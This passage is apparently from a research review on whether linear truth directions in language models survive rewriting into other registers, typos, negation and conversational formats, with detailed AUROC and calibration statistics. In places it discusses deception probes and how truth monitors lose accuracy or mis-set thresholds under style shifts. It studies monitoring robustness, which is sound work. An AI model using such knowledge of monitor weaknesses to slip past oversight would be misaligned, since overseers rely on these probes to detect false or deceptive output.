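Steering experiments need random directions as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction changes a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1. A stricter control is a content-free direction, such as the difference between the averages of two random groups of true texts. This direction lies where activations normally vary, unlike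 a random vector, but has no systematic connection with truth.

The rewrites also need checking. Mishra and colleagues found that the rewriter corrected false answers unless its instructions included an example of a preserved error. These corrections made the "false" label wrong. They asked two other models to flag such corrections and any added hedges. At the stricter of two cutoffs, GPT-5 Nano rejected 40 percent of 300 rewrites of false answers, while Grok 4.3 rejected only one rewrite. The average drop in AUROC was nearly the same whichever judge they used, but the judges disagreed too much to establish how many rewrites kept their meaning.

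Using several models to rewrite the texts reduces the risk that a result depends on one model's writing patterns. With texts from Gemini instead of Claude, the average drop was similar (0.079), but for Llama-3-8B it shrank from 0.104 to 0.012, on a sample of only 100 facts. Human-written text is a better safeguard if people wrote all of it. In the test on questions from the public, Claude extracted the correct claims from clinicians' replies and edited them to produce the false ones, so only the questions were written entirely by people.

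### How small a drop counts as none

A small experiment can miss a large drop, so a drop that is not statistically significant does not show that two registers are equal, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.802 on textbook prose (95 percent interval 0.74 to 0.86) and 0.731 on patient language (0.67 to 0.79). The intervals overlap, which they note does not show that the two conditions are equal, and the best estimate is a loss of 0.071. Because both scores come from the same facts, an interval for the drop itself is more useful. A researcher can compute it by resampling facts and keeping all versions of each fact together.

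An equivalence test requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the margin is 0.05, the 90 percent confidence interval for the drop must lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a larger loss and one against a larger gain. An estimated drop of 0.02 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10 shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The same estimate with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 shows that a difference exists but is too small to matter.

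Showing equality often takes more data than researchers have. With 100 test facts, the intervals above extend about 0.06 on either side. If the errors in the two registers were independent, the 90 percent interval for the drop would extend about 0.07 on either side, so the experiment would fail the 0.05 test even if it found no drop. Passing would take at least about 200 facts, and more if the observed drop were not exactly zero. Using the same facts in both registers usually narrows the interval for the drop and reduces the number of facts needed, because a fact that is hard in one register tends to be hard in the other.

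The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because after a drop of 0.07 it is easy to decide that 0.10 is acceptable. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another, they decided in advance that keeping at least 80 percent of a direction's performance would count as strong sharing and keeping less than 50 percent as weak. Nine of their twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering results fell between the two limits. They describe the overall pattern, that probes transferred better than steering vectors, as a tendency.

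A fixed margin in AUROC also means different things at different levels. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the share of misranked pairs, from 1 to 3 percent, while a fall from 0.75 to 0.73 raises it only from 25 to 27 percent. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also convert AUROC into a measure of separation,

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Their transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC but only 65 to 79 percent of the separation. Margins for the other tests need the same care: a tolerable loss of alignment, of accuracy at a fixed cutoff, or of steering effect is a separate decision each time.

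### What a text claims and how credible it seems

Register should not change a model's representation of what a text claims, but it may reasonably change the representation of how likely the claim is to be true. A careful reader of the metformin examples might trust the textbook sentence more than the casual message, because textbooks have editors and most of the claims in them are true.

Suppose that 95 percent of textbook claims and 70 percent of claims in casual messages are true. By Bayes' rule, the reader's odds that a claim is true are

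odds = (odds for its register) × (strength of the reader's other evidence)

The starting odds are 19 to 1 for the textbook and 7 to 3 for the message. The effect of register depends on what the reader already knows:

| Other evidence about the claim | Textbook | Casual message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 in favour | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| None | 95% | 70% |
| 1,000 to 1 against | 1.9% | 0.2% |

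On a logarithmic scale, register adds a constant to the reader's confidence, which here is 2.1 higher for the textbook. Scores of 0 and 1 in one register and 10 and 11 in another show the same kind of constant shift. A truth probe that fails the threshold test may therefore be detecting a reasonable estimate of reliability.

If register affects a model's confidence only as evidence about the source, it should have little effect for facts the model knows well, though it may matter for unfamiliar claims. Its effect should also shrink when the prompt names the source, for instance by attributing a casual message to a professor of pharmacology. A probe for which claim a text makes (for example, that metformin acts on the liver or that it acts on the kidneys) should transfer across registers in all these cases.

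Mishra and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's best cutoff was higher for patient language than for textbook prose, so scores ran higher in the less formal register. That does not look like a simple discount for informality. They also reviewed the model's most confident probe errors by hand. Plausible but wrong answers made up five of the eight cases they list for patient language, five of eight for colloquial text, and two of eight for textbook prose. The researchers suggest that informal phrasing makes wrong answers sound more natural. The counts are tiny, but if the suggestion is right, informal register makes false claims more credible without making them more likely to be true.

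### Relations among concepts

A weaker notion of invariance lets the directions change with context as long as the relations among concepts stay the same. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) treats two sets of representations as equivalent if a transformation of a chosen kind, such as a rotation, closely aligns one with the other. The paper compares different models, but the definition also makes sense for two registers in one model.

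Invariance up to rotation and rescaling is too weak to test on a single yes/no property, because a rotation and a rescaling can turn any direction into any other. Even the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it. The test becomes informative only with many concepts, when a transformation fitted on some of them correctly predicts the directions of the others.

Numbers are a convenient test case because the relations between them are known. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four models sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 for counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. The arrangements of the nine numbers in different tasks nearly coincided after rotation, shifting and rescaling, with an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the number labels were shuffled. Yet in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation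 in one task usually accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in another. The relations between the numbers were therefore stable even though the directions changed, but the study varied the task, not the register.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examines how context moves individual concepts. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that asked the model to think of, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in each of the others. If a context added the same vector to every word, as register does in the additive model, all the words would shift in the same direction. Unrelated shifts would lie about 90 degrees from their average. The published spread corresponds to typical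 angles of about 38 to 50 degrees, so the words had much of their shift in common, but a sizeable part was specific to each word. The shifts varied less in direction for concrete words than for abstract ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because their relations remain consistent. However, their tests of shared geometry compare different models in the same context. Two models could shift "justice" and "hammer" in similar ways when the context changes, even if that shift alters the relation between the two words. The number experiments test more directly whether relations stay the same across contexts, but only for a small and unusually orderly set of concepts.

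Similarity scores have a further limitation, as Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, explain. Common measures such as centred kernel alignment give the same result whether two representations share directions or are rotated copies of each other, and neither result shows that the model uses them in the same way. Their own experiment is causal. It compares sums and subtractions in text with the same problems shown as images, in Gemma4-12B. For each condition, they found a set of 22 directions such that copying an activation's position along them from one problem to another also transferred the answer. They then used the directions from one condition in another and measured

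recovery = (effect of reused directions − effect of random ones) / (effect of native directions − effect of random ones)

Recovery averaged 53 percent with the same operation in text and images. Rotating the changes before applying them raised recovery to 72 percent, and rescaling them as well raised it to 91 percent, on arithmetic problems not used in the fit. A random rotation failed. The model therefore represents numbers in text and images with nearly the same geometry but in partly different directions.

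Juan and colleagues also checked whether the match came only from the digit the model was about to print. They removed the nine directions that distinguish the ten digits in the output layer, and the remaining 13 directions still encoded the number. Register experiments need a similar check. Mishra and colleagues ask the same yes/no question after every text, so a direction that looks the same in all registers might reflect the "Yes" or "No" the model is about to give. For their two larger models, the probability the model assigned to "Yes" predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

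Even with stable relations, a monitor that applies one frozen probe to every text would fail on the perpendicular directions. It would need to identify each text's register and apply the right transformation before scoring it. Fitting that transformation requires matched texts from both registers but no truth labels, which is an advantage over training a new probe. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only on neutral text, and their transferred probes show that this approach can work between models.

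The transformation also has to hold for texts unlike those used to fit it. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truth and sentiment. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that rotations aligned the final layers of five models well enough to match English sentences with unfamiliar grammar, but not mathematical or logical notation. Both results concern pairs or groups of models, and a map between registers of one model might generalise better. But a deployed monitor will also encounter registers for which nobody has fitted a map, and messages that switch register partway through. For those texts, it needs a probe and a threshold that work unchanged.

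## Does a direction for true and false claims survive rewriting into other registers?

The most direct test so far is a medical benchmark that Mishra and colleagues described in a September 2026 preprint. Its 500 facts come from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude rewrote them for every register, including the textbook one. For example, "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in a clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the colloquial version.

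The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on the textbook versions of 400 facts, at every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then froze it and tested it on the other 100 facts in all four registers, or 200 texts per register. It had these AUROCs:

| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.608 | 0.661 |
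| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |

Mishra and colleagues report a mean drop of 0.095 across the three other registers. The means in the table give 0.090, apparently because the researchers computed the activations twice and textbook prose averaged 0.780 the second time. The drop ranges from 0.064 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.126 in Qwen2.5-7B, with no clear trend with model size. Clinical notes are the hardest register for every model, while Gemma-2-2B shows no drop on patient language.

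### Is a drop of 0.095 small?

Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction "largely robust" to register. But the textbook probe's AUROC is only 0.275 above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the 0.095 drop removes about a third of that advantage. On clinical notes, the probe loses more than half of it, and the separation measure d′ falls from 1.07 to 0.47. In three of the four models, the 95 percent intervals for textbook prose and clinical notes do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain that loss.

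The drop also depends on how the layer is chosen. It is 0.095 when using the layer that did best on each register's test facts. The mean drop is 0.080 when using one layer per model, chosen for the best average over all four registers. When the layer is chosen from textbook texts alone, the drop is 0.160, nearly three fifths of the probe's advantage over chance.

A direction can score highly at a given layer in the training condition and still fail to generalise there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows this for negation rather than register. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, yet in layers 4 to 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated statements only in the middle layers.

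Mishra and colleagues base their conclusion partly on comparisons with other kinds of change. Probes trained on seven medical specialties lost only 0.031 on eight others. The textbook probe lost 0.12 on the medical questions of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The drop for register looks small next to the drops on these two benchmarks.

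However, these figures come from layers chosen in different ways. The figures for the other two collections use the layer that was best on textbook prose, whereas the 0.095 for a change of register uses the best layer for each register. If the layer is always chosen on textbook prose, the drop is 0.160 for a change of register and 0.12 for the move to MMLU. If the best layer is used in each case, the drops are 0.095 and about 0.11. A change of register is therefore about as damaging as a move to MMLU, and only the move to MedMCQA is clearly worse.

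The rewrites differ a great deal from ordinary exam prose. The researchers measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting each next token, and found averages of 8.6 for textbook versions, 13.1 for patient language, 51.6 for colloquial text and 62.0 for clinical notes. The drops in AUROC follow the same order, though three registers would line up this way by chance one time in six. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth signals weaken as statements look less like a model's training text, but it concerns much smaller changes, such as typos. Mishra and colleagues conclude that such brittleness does not extend to broad changes of style, but the loss of half the signal on clinical notes fits that conclusion poorly.

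### A weaker signal or a different direction

Probes trained in the other registers help to show whether the textbook probe does worse there because the signal is weaker or because its direction is different. The scores below are averages over the four models, with the best layer for each case:

| Test register | Trained on textbook prose | Trained on the test register | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
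| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.725 |

Probes score low on clinical notes regardless of the register they were trained on. A probe trained on clinical notes scores higher on textbook prose (0.731) than on new clinical notes (0.684). The direction it learns transfers well, so the low scores are mostly due to the notes themselves, perhaps because they contain so few words.

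In patient language, by contrast, the textbook probe does not capture all of the signal. A probe trained on patient language scores 0.790 there, so the signal is at least as strong as in textbook prose. The same probe scores 0.778 on textbook prose, almost exactly what the textbook probe scores. One direction therefore works well in both registers, but training on textbook prose alone does not find it. With 100 test facts, differences of a few hundredths could be noise.

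Training probes on a mixture of all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 in score outside textbook prose. For Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, the gain on clinical notes was more than 0.12. Textbook scores fell by at most 0.033. Most of this comparison used the layer that suited the textbook probe. With each probe at its own best layer, as in the table, the average gain is only 0.033. The gain may not come from the variety of registers, since training on patient language alone gives an average of 0.728 over the four registers, compared with 0.729 for the mixture.

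The mixed probe scores within 0.023 of each register's own probe, so one direction can work fairly well for all four registers. It could still be a compromise between directions that differ by register. Mishra and colleagues report scores but not the angles between the directions, so their results do not settle this.

The method of finding the direction matters most on clinical notes. With the same layer and textbook training data, the difference of means beat logistic regression on clinical notes in all four models, by 0.070 on average. Its mean register drop was 0.075, though it also started lower on textbook prose, at 0.754 compared with 0.776 for logistic regression. Its lead on clinical notes grew to 0.118 when activations came from the first token of the answer instead of the end of the question.

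Logistic regression's penalty on large weights is probably too weak to stop the probe from fitting textbook prose too closely. They suggest that the penalty causes this close fit, which seems unlikely because, with equal numbers of true and false texts, a stronger penalty moves the logistic-regression direction towards the difference of means. The probe has 800 training texts and between 2,304 and 4,096 weights to set, so it can easily fit small regularities of textbook prose that clinical notes lack. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that simple averages are enough for general knowledge questions too. In nine models, a rule that compared a text's distances from the average correct and average incorrect answers, within a few dimensions selected using the labels, came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe.

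The models' own judgments of correctness degraded less across registers than the probe did. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" to predict correctness. Its score fell by 0.063 across registers, and on clinical notes it slightly outperformed the probe in all four models. Some of the information that the textbook direction misses therefore still reaches the output.

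### Why rankings survive better than thresholds

A shift that is the same for every text in a register leaves the ranking within that register intact but can carry the whole group past a fixed threshold. The scores for Llama-3-8B show how much this matters. Half of the 200 texts in each register are correct, and the number that the probe labels "correct" follows from the accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report:

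| Register | Labelled "correct" at a cutoff of 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 73 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 149 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 64 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

The cutoff of 0.5 happens to suit textbook prose, where the probe labels exactly half of the texts "correct". On clinical notes, the probe labels three quarters "correct", including 65 of the 100 false ones. For Gemma-3-4B, the error is in the opposite direction, with only 15 of the 200 clinical notes labeled "correct".

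The best cutoffs range from 0.04 to 1.00, but this range exaggerates the problem. Many of the probe's outputs are very close to 0 or 1, so the cutoff can move a long way without reclassifying many texts. On patient language, moving it from 0.5 to 0.97 corrects a net 6 of the 200 labels. Fewer patient texts than textbook texts score above 0.5, so a high best cutoff doesn't mean that scores are high throughout a register. Register therefore changes the spread of the scores as well as their average, which a constant shift cannot explain.

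The outputs are also unreliable as probabilities. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a classifier gives and the share of cases in which it is right, and values below 0.05 usually count as good. The error averaged 0.231 on textbook prose and 0.341 over all registers. Rescaling the outputs with a small labelled sample reduced the overall error to 0.135, so a monitor would need labelled examples and still be badly calibrated.

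### The rewriter's influence

Claude wrote both the training and test texts, and the MedMCQA results suggest that this affects the probe's score. On the original items, the textbook probe had an AUROC of 0.561. When Claude turned 100 of the questions into longer MedQA-style cases without changing the answers, the AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.559. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.727.

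The probe may therefore rely partly on how Claude writes true and false answers, such as its tendency to make the true ones longer. These habits could carry over across registers, which would make the truth direction look more robust than it is. They may also explain the drop on MMLU, whose answers Claude did not rewrite. The probe averages about 0.65 there, the same as a probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answer options.

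With Gemini as the rewriter, the drop averaged 0.079 but varied widely between models. It was 0.118 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.113 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.073 for Gemma-2-2B and only 0.012 for Llama-3-8B. Mishra and colleagues say that the registers kept the same order of difficulty. However, in their scores for each register, which include facts from the training set, clinical notes score slightly higher than both patient and colloquial language. It is therefore unclear whether clinical notes are hard in general or only when Claude writes them.

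The researchers also repeated the experiment within MedMCQA. They trained new probes on Claude's textbook versions of 80 facts and tested them on 20 others. The mean drop was 0.107, and clinical notes were again the hardest register. This extends the finding to another exam but adds little independent evidence, because there were 40 test texts per register and the rewriter was the same.

The 84 questions from the public came from Reddit. Claude made the false claims for this test by negating the true ones or swapping a key term, such as a drug or an organ. The textbook probe had the following AUROCs, next to its scores on Claude's patient language:

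| Model | Human-written questions | Claude's patient language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.542 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.606 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.680 | 0.730 |

The two larger models keep most of their performance, while the interval for Gemma-2-2B includes chance. True and false claims have almost the same length here, so length cannot explain the successes. Negation might contribute to them, because some of the false claims are negated versions of true ones. Among the errors the researchers examined by hand, the probe had labeled several true statements containing "not" as false, and this tendency would raise its score on these pairs. The questions also cover different topics from the exam, so the smaller models' losses do not measure the effect of register alone.

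### Limits of the medical study

All the wrong answers in the main benchmark began as exam options, which experts write to be plausible. A model's own mistakes may look different, particularly in a long reply that is partly correct. The models tested are also small by current standards. Ying and colleagues saw similar patterns of transfer between kinds of truth in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so size may matter less than expected. But nobody seems to have repeated the register test on a larger model, and no other group seems to have replicated it.

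Mishra and colleagues did not steer their models, so their results do not show whether the direction affects the answers in any register. Cho and colleagues added a correctness direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B, which changed its rate of false answers to general knowledge questions by 9.1 percentage points. A register experiment would repeat this with matched rewrites and compare the effect sizes.

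### Other experiments on style

Two studies change the style of news articles and examine a model's verdict on them without training a probe. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether articles were real or fake, before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. To see how the verdict formed, they also used the logit lens, which passes the activation at each layer through the model's output step.

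Objective and neutral rewrites changed the calibration error by −0.026 to +0.100. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.216 to 0.404 and reduced accuracy to 58–83 percent of its original level. These losses appeared mainly in the upper layers, where the answer forms.

Singh and colleagues also used an attack that rewrites fake news in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real news in the style of a tabloid, reversing the usual link between register and truth. On one collection of articles, the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B fell from 87 to 37 percent, well below chance, as expected if its verdicts depend on register. But the question "real or fake news?" can be read as being about the source as well as the claims, and register is reasonable evidence about a source. A sensational rewrite may also exaggerate the facts. Singh and colleagues add that unusual text might harm the models'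 performance on any task. They could test this by asking the models for the topic of the same articles.

Results for newer models are less consistent. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested models on 50 genuine celebrity gossip articles and on versions rewritten as hard news. Most verdicts stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 wrongly called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake, so the more serious register made its judgements slightly less accurate.

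*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) uses a method closer to the medical study's, but probes a different property. Its probes distinguish answers that Gemma 3 models gave when told to lie from answers they gave when told to be honest. Further prompts asked for answers in eight styles, including formal academic prose and slang. The model wrote a new answer each time, so the answers are not matched rewrites.

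Probes trained on plain answers often failed when the style changed. In the largest model, this depended heavily on the layer, with the probe near chance at one layer and mostly accurate a few layers later. Probes trained on four of the styles worked well on the other four, including slang. But they scored correct answers as high as lies when the model had been told to lie and answered correctly anyway. The probes were therefore probably detecting the instruction to lie across styles, rather than the falsehood of the answer.

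## Why do other experiments find that truth directions fail when the wording changes?

In the medical study, a truth probe trained on textbook prose kept about two thirds of its advantage over chance in other registers. Other researchers report large losses from changes that look trivial, such as a few typos, the word "not", or small talk at the end of a conversation. These changes affect wording, meaning and format, and none of the researchers set out to vary register. The experiments also differ in whether the researchers froze or refitted the probe, and in which layer and token they read. These differences in method explain much of the disagreement.

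### Typos, word order and translation

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, an October 2025 study from Meta and the University of Zurich, covers the widest range of changes. The researchers took true and false statements from four benchmarks and altered them in five ways:

- typos, with one to five characters changed
- stray punctuation marks, every 25 characters at the mildest and every 5 at the most severe
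- negation, which also swaps the labels "true" and "false"
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They trained more than 2,000 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also asked each model directly whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers.

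To put such different changes on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers checked this measure against the training data of the OLMo models, which is public. Among the versions of one benchmark, those with higher perplexity tended to contain sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

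They then plotted the AUROC for each altered version against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A slope of zero means that unfamiliar wording does no harm, and a negative slope means that truth becomes harder to read as the text gets stranger. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and the slopes were negative everywhere:

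| Benchmark | Linear probe | Neural probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple statements) | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (some reasoning needed) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

These numbers show the direction of the effect better than its size. The researchers call the slopes standardised, but Llama-3.1-70B has a slope of −5.30 on MMLU. A fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, so it cannot go below −1.

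The effect is also less universal than the study claims. For Gemma-3-4B, the neural probe's slope was −0.07 on simple statements, with a standard error of 0.07, and positive on MMLU. This doesn't show that Gemma is robust, because its linear probes may have learned nothing. Their slopes were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four benchmarks, which is what we would see if they scored every version at chance.

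### What the refitted probes show

The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so a fall in AUROC suggests that truth is harder to read along any direction in that version. They conclude that the model's knowledge is tied to familiar wording, but the fall could have at least three other causes.

One possible explanation is that changing the wording also changes the meaning. A typo can turn one name or number into another, and a machine translation can be wrong. If a random share ε of the altered statements ends up with the wrong label, even a perfect truth probe has an AUROC of only 1 − ε. Wrong labels on one statement in ten would lower it to 0.9. The researchers chose changes that ought to preserve meaning but don't report how many statements lost it.

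Another possible explanation is that the model no longer understands the sentence. Its direct answers also got worse, and for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements they declined faster than the probes did. The researchers repeated the MMLU test using only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, and the slope was at least as steep (−0.67 for the neural probe, compared with −0.53 for all questions). The decline therefore doesn't happen because the model lacks the facts, but a model can know a fact and still fail to understand a garbled question about it. Training a second probe on the same activations to identify each statement's topic would help test this. If that probe failed along with the truth probe, the model would be having trouble reading the statement in general.

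Truth can also become hard for a probe to read in ordinary sentences if the model has more to work out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained and tested on such statements was nearly perfect when the list had two cities, but its AUROC fell to about 0.75 with five. Most of that drop had already appeared with three.

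The third possible cause is that the researchers read the probe's input from the wrong layer or token. They refitted the probe's weights but kept the layer that had worked best on the original text, and they used only the statement's final token. Yoda word order changes which word comes last, and a model may need more layers or more tokens to process odd phrasing. Results from Llama-3.1-70B offer some evidence for this. Its neural probe had a slope of −1.53 on simple statements, much steeper than the 8B model's, but its direct answers had a slope of only −0.37. The model gives those answers after a further question, so it has extra tokens to work out whether the statement is true. The study also tried the same six layers in nearly every model: layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. In a model with 80 layers, this skips more than 40 in the middle.

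In Llama-3.1-8B, typos, changes to punctuation and Yoda-style word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered the AUROC more, although it hardly changed perplexity, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the refitted probes.

### Negation

That last result is surprising because truth probes are known for failing on negation. In 2024 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained neural probes on true and false statements and found that the probes failed on negated versions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20 percent. The two findings are compatible because these probes were not retrained on negated statements. Truth can still be readable in negated statements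 even when the direction learned from affirmative ones stops working.

Researchers disagree about why the direction stops working. Bürger and colleagues trace the failure to their second direction, t_P, which reverses under negation. They found that the same two dimensions were enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to weak models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them without retraining on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six only in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as working, which is a low bar. But using the same facts in the affirmative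 and negated statements makes the test harder, because a probe that had memorised which city goes with which country would rank the negated statements backwards.

Layer depth is another explanation, and it may partly account for the other two. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounts for about 38 percent and the general truth direction for 9 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounts for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the other, whose share is falling. The two-direction account may therefore describe an intermediate stage, after which the model represents truth in much the same way in affirmative and negated statements.

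Bao and colleagues read only one layer per model. In the 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, which is within this transition, and a probe a few layers later might have worked on more topics. Until someone compares the models across all their layers, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from capability and how much from the stage of processing at the chosen layer.

### Conversations, questions and instructions

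A frozen probe can also fail when a statement stays the same and only the text around it changes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed 5,202 true and false statements at the end of three kinds of short conversation. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. In Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, a direction trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the longer ones. Training the direction on the short conversations instead did not help.

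The remedy was to end every conversation with the same request, asking the model to judge whether the conversation contained a lie. Directions trained on short conversations then transferred much better to long ones, but slightly worse among the short ones. Ending with an irrelevant request to count letters also helped, though less. So part of the failure came from reading the last token after the conversation had moved on, and part of the improvement came from giving every text the same ending. But asking for a verdict also prepares the model to give one, so the improved direction may partly reflect the answer it is about to give.

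Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before applying a probe. This removes any shift between formats, so the experiment tests the direction but not the threshold. They point out that a monitor applied to a single conversation couldn't determine which average to subtract.

Switching from statements to questions and answers harms truth probes less than small talk does. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to exam and trivia questions paired with answers. On the exam questions, these probes generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. The model generated its own answers to the trivia questions, and 55 percent of them were correct. The probe accepted 80 percent of these answers, of which 64 percent were correct. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the rejected answers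 were correct, so the probe's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances.

An instruction before the statement can also change the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Probes trained on bare arithmetic statements and then frozen lost much of their AUROC on the prompted versions at the layers where arithmetic truth first becomes readable in bare statements, because with the question added it becomes readable only at later layers. For simple facts about cities, performance dipped at a few layers and then recovered.

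The truth directions with and without the question had low cosine similarity. But directions trained under differently worded questions, such as "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" and "Are you able to evaluate the truthfulness of the following statement?", were closely aligned. Giving the model a task therefore changed the direction far more than rewording the task did. In a control, the prompt put the words "Green table running bright" before the statement and kept the same "Answer:" at the end. Truth emerged at much the same layers as in bare statements, so neither the extra length nor the new final token explains the effect of adding the question.

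In the medical study, the same yes/no question followed every text, which may have kept the truth direction more stable across registers than it would be when the model reads text without a question.

### One truth direction or many

Some researchers conclude that there is no general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven question sets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the trivia sets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and the researchers describe the directions as nearly perpendicular.

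A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "nearly orthogonal" is a poor description of it. In the main model's 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so even a value of 0.3 would indicate a good deal in common. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few dimensions, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sparse probe chooses more or less arbitrarily among dimensions that carry the same signal.

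Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report lower similarities. They computed the average difference between correct and incorrect answers from fifty questions per task. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions had cosine similarities below 0.15. Noise accounts for part of this, because their signal-to-noise figures imply that two independent estimates of the science direction would have a similarity of only about 0.6 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B. Using the science direction to choose answers in related exam subjects was still 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. The direction failed to transfer only to the questions about misconceptions.

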